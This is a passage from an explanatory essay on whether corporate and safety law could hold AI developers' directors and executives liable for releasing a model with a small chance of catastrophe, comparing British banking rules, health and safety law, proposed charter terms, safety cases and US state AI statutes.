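Nobody appears to have been convicted under section 36, and regulators have fined only a handful of people under the wider regime. The best known is Jes Staley, who was chief executive of Barclays when he was fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. There could be so few cases because bankers have become more careful or because regulators find cases hard to bring. About 95% of firms surveyed for a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority said the regime had improved individual behaviour,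 but they may have been reluctant to criticise it to their own supervisor.

### Punishing exposure to risk

Precedents also exist outside banking. Tretzmueller-Szauer (2024) notes in *Know your duties* that directors face a growing number of liabilities outside the Companies Act, including for health and safety.

Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, an employer can be convicted of exposing the public to a risk even if nobody is hurt. In a 1993 case about the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors had only to show that badly maintained cooling towers had exposed the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. The employer then has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent the risk. Under section 37, a director is also guilty if the company committed the offence with her consent or because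 of her neglect, and she can go to prison for up to two years.

This is close to what a law on diffuse risk would need, because it does not require a loss to the company, an identified victim or a dishonest director. Nobody appears to have used it against an AI developer, and a court might doubt that a law written for factories and building sites covers the release of a model. The argument for coverage would be stronger if the model controlled machinery. Judges would also have to decide what precautions were reasonably practicable in an industry that disagrees about them.

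### Rewriting the general duty

A British campaign has proposed a Better Business Act that would change section 172 for every company. The Act would give companies the purpose of benefiting their shareholders while also benefiting society and the environment, and would commit them to reducing the harm they cause, with the goal of eliminating it. Parliament has not adopted the proposal.

The campaign's draft would change the aim of the duty but keep the belief test. A director would still have to act in the way she "considers, in good faith," most likely to advance the company's purpose. In the release case, she could no longer admit that release was bad for outsiders and defend it as good for shareholders. But if she sincerely thought the danger was negligible, she would be no more exposed to liability than she is now.

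The EU considered a milder change. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive requiring directors to take into account how their decisions affect human rights, climate change and the environment, as Board Agenda, a governance magazine, reported at the time. Member states objected that this duty interfered with national company law and might undermine directors' duty to act in their company's interests. The final directive of 2024 left the proposed duty out. It would have added little in England, where section 172 already requires directors to have regard to the community and the environment.

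Changing who enforces the duty might be a more useful reform. Board Agenda also reports a British Academy proposal to give regulators power to hold directors to account. A regulator would not need to own shares, persuade a judge that the lawsuit was good for the company, or rely on damages to recover its costs.

Parliament could replace the belief test with a duty on directors to take reasonable care that their company does not cause a catastrophe. The claimant in the release case would then have to show that no reasonable director would have exposed the public to that risk. She would not have to prove insincerity, but both sides would need experts on whether 0.5% was the right estimate.

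### Charter terms and signatures

Section 365(c) allows a PBC's charter to make failure to balance a breach of loyalty, without new legislation. A claimant would still have to prove that the directors had not balanced the three interests. The charter could make this easier by naming steps that directors must take. For instance, it could define releasing a model without reading an outside laboratory's report as a failure to balance. Investors might resist such a term, and those with enough votes could later remove it.

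Lawmakers could also require directors to sign a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The nearest attempt in AI was California's *SB 1047* (2024), one version of which provided for annual certification reports from developers. An early draft would have had a senior officer sign under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers removed the perjury penalty, and the governor vetoed the bill.

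Requiring each director to sign a statement that she had read the safety report, with her reasons for accepting the risk, would help a claimant prove what the director believed. At present a board can keep brief minutes that reveal almost nothing. A director who had signed could not later claim that she had never seen the report, and a claimant could compare her stated reasons with her private messages. The signature would not by itself make a model safer, and lawyers might write the same paragraph for every director to sign.

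At the White House in September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". A shareholder could not treat a breach of the accord as a breach of the law. The new committees could even help directors, because a board that has one is harder to accuse of having no system of oversight. But the auditors' reports might give directors warnings they could not later deny receiving.

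If Parliament or a state extended the British rules to AI, these are the facts that somebody would have to prove in the release case:

| Rule | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Section 172 today | The director did not honestly think release was good for the company, or was disloyal | Director |
| SB 53 on statements | The company misled people about the danger | Company |
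| SB 53 on frameworks | The company did not do what it had promised | Company |
| EU AI Act | The company intentionally or carelessly failed to assess or reduce the risk | Company |
| Senior Managers Regime, extended to AI | The company broke a rule and the responsible executive had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it | Executive |
| Section 36 offence, extended to AI | The executive knew of the risk, behaved far below the expected standard and caused a catastrophe | Executive |
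| Better Business Act | The director did not honestly think release served shareholders and society | Director |

### Objections to stricter duties

After a catastrophe, almost any earlier decision can look careless. This objection is strong against the section 36 offence, which prosecutors can use only after a failure. It is much weaker against a rule that requires a particular test before release, because a regulator can check compliance before anyone knows how the release will turn out.

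Directors might refuse good risks along with bad ones, as Chancellor Allen feared in Gagliardi. Release at a 0.05% chance of catastrophe would be good for people as a whole, but a director might still vote against it for fear of losing her house or going to prison.

How much personal liability deters a director depends on the penalty and her chance of paying it. Suppose she would have to pay $10 million after a catastrophe. At a 0.05% risk, her expected cost is $5,000, which should not frighten many directors away from a good project. At a 0.5% risk it is $50,000, which would hardly deter an executive who expected a $50 million bonus. If she would instead pay $10 million for skipping a required test, and a regulator had an even chance of catching her, her expected cost of skipping it would be $5 million. Penalties for skipped precautions can therefore deter a reckless executive without punishing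 a careful one who is unlucky.

Personal liability might also make good directors harder to recruit, especially outsiders who work part-time and depend on executives for information. The Senior Managers Regime partly avoids this problem by concentrating on executives and the people who chair the board and its main committees. British banks have continued to fill those jobs, but regulators have punished very few people, so strict enforcement might still deter candidates.

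Judges are not experts on AI. In ClientEarth v Shell, the judge was unwilling to supervise a company's climate strategy, and a court might be just as reluctant to decide how long a developer should test a model. But judges already decide medical negligence claims with the help of expert witnesses. The greater difficulty is that AI developers have few established standards comparable to those for medical treatment. A specialist regulator could write minimum standards for judges to apply, though it would have to revise them often as models changed.

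Developers might respond to stricter duties by incorporating elsewhere, as SpaceX did. This is a serious objection to changing company law in one state, but safety statutes are harder to escape. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes a similar rule in Illinois. To avoid these laws, a developer would have to give up its customers in both states as well as its offices there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together set a national standard in practice.

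Congress could replace that standard with a stricter or a weaker one. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on the three states' rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*. If Congress copied only the current terms of those rules and barred states from adding to them, New York could not later set minimum standards for developers' promises.
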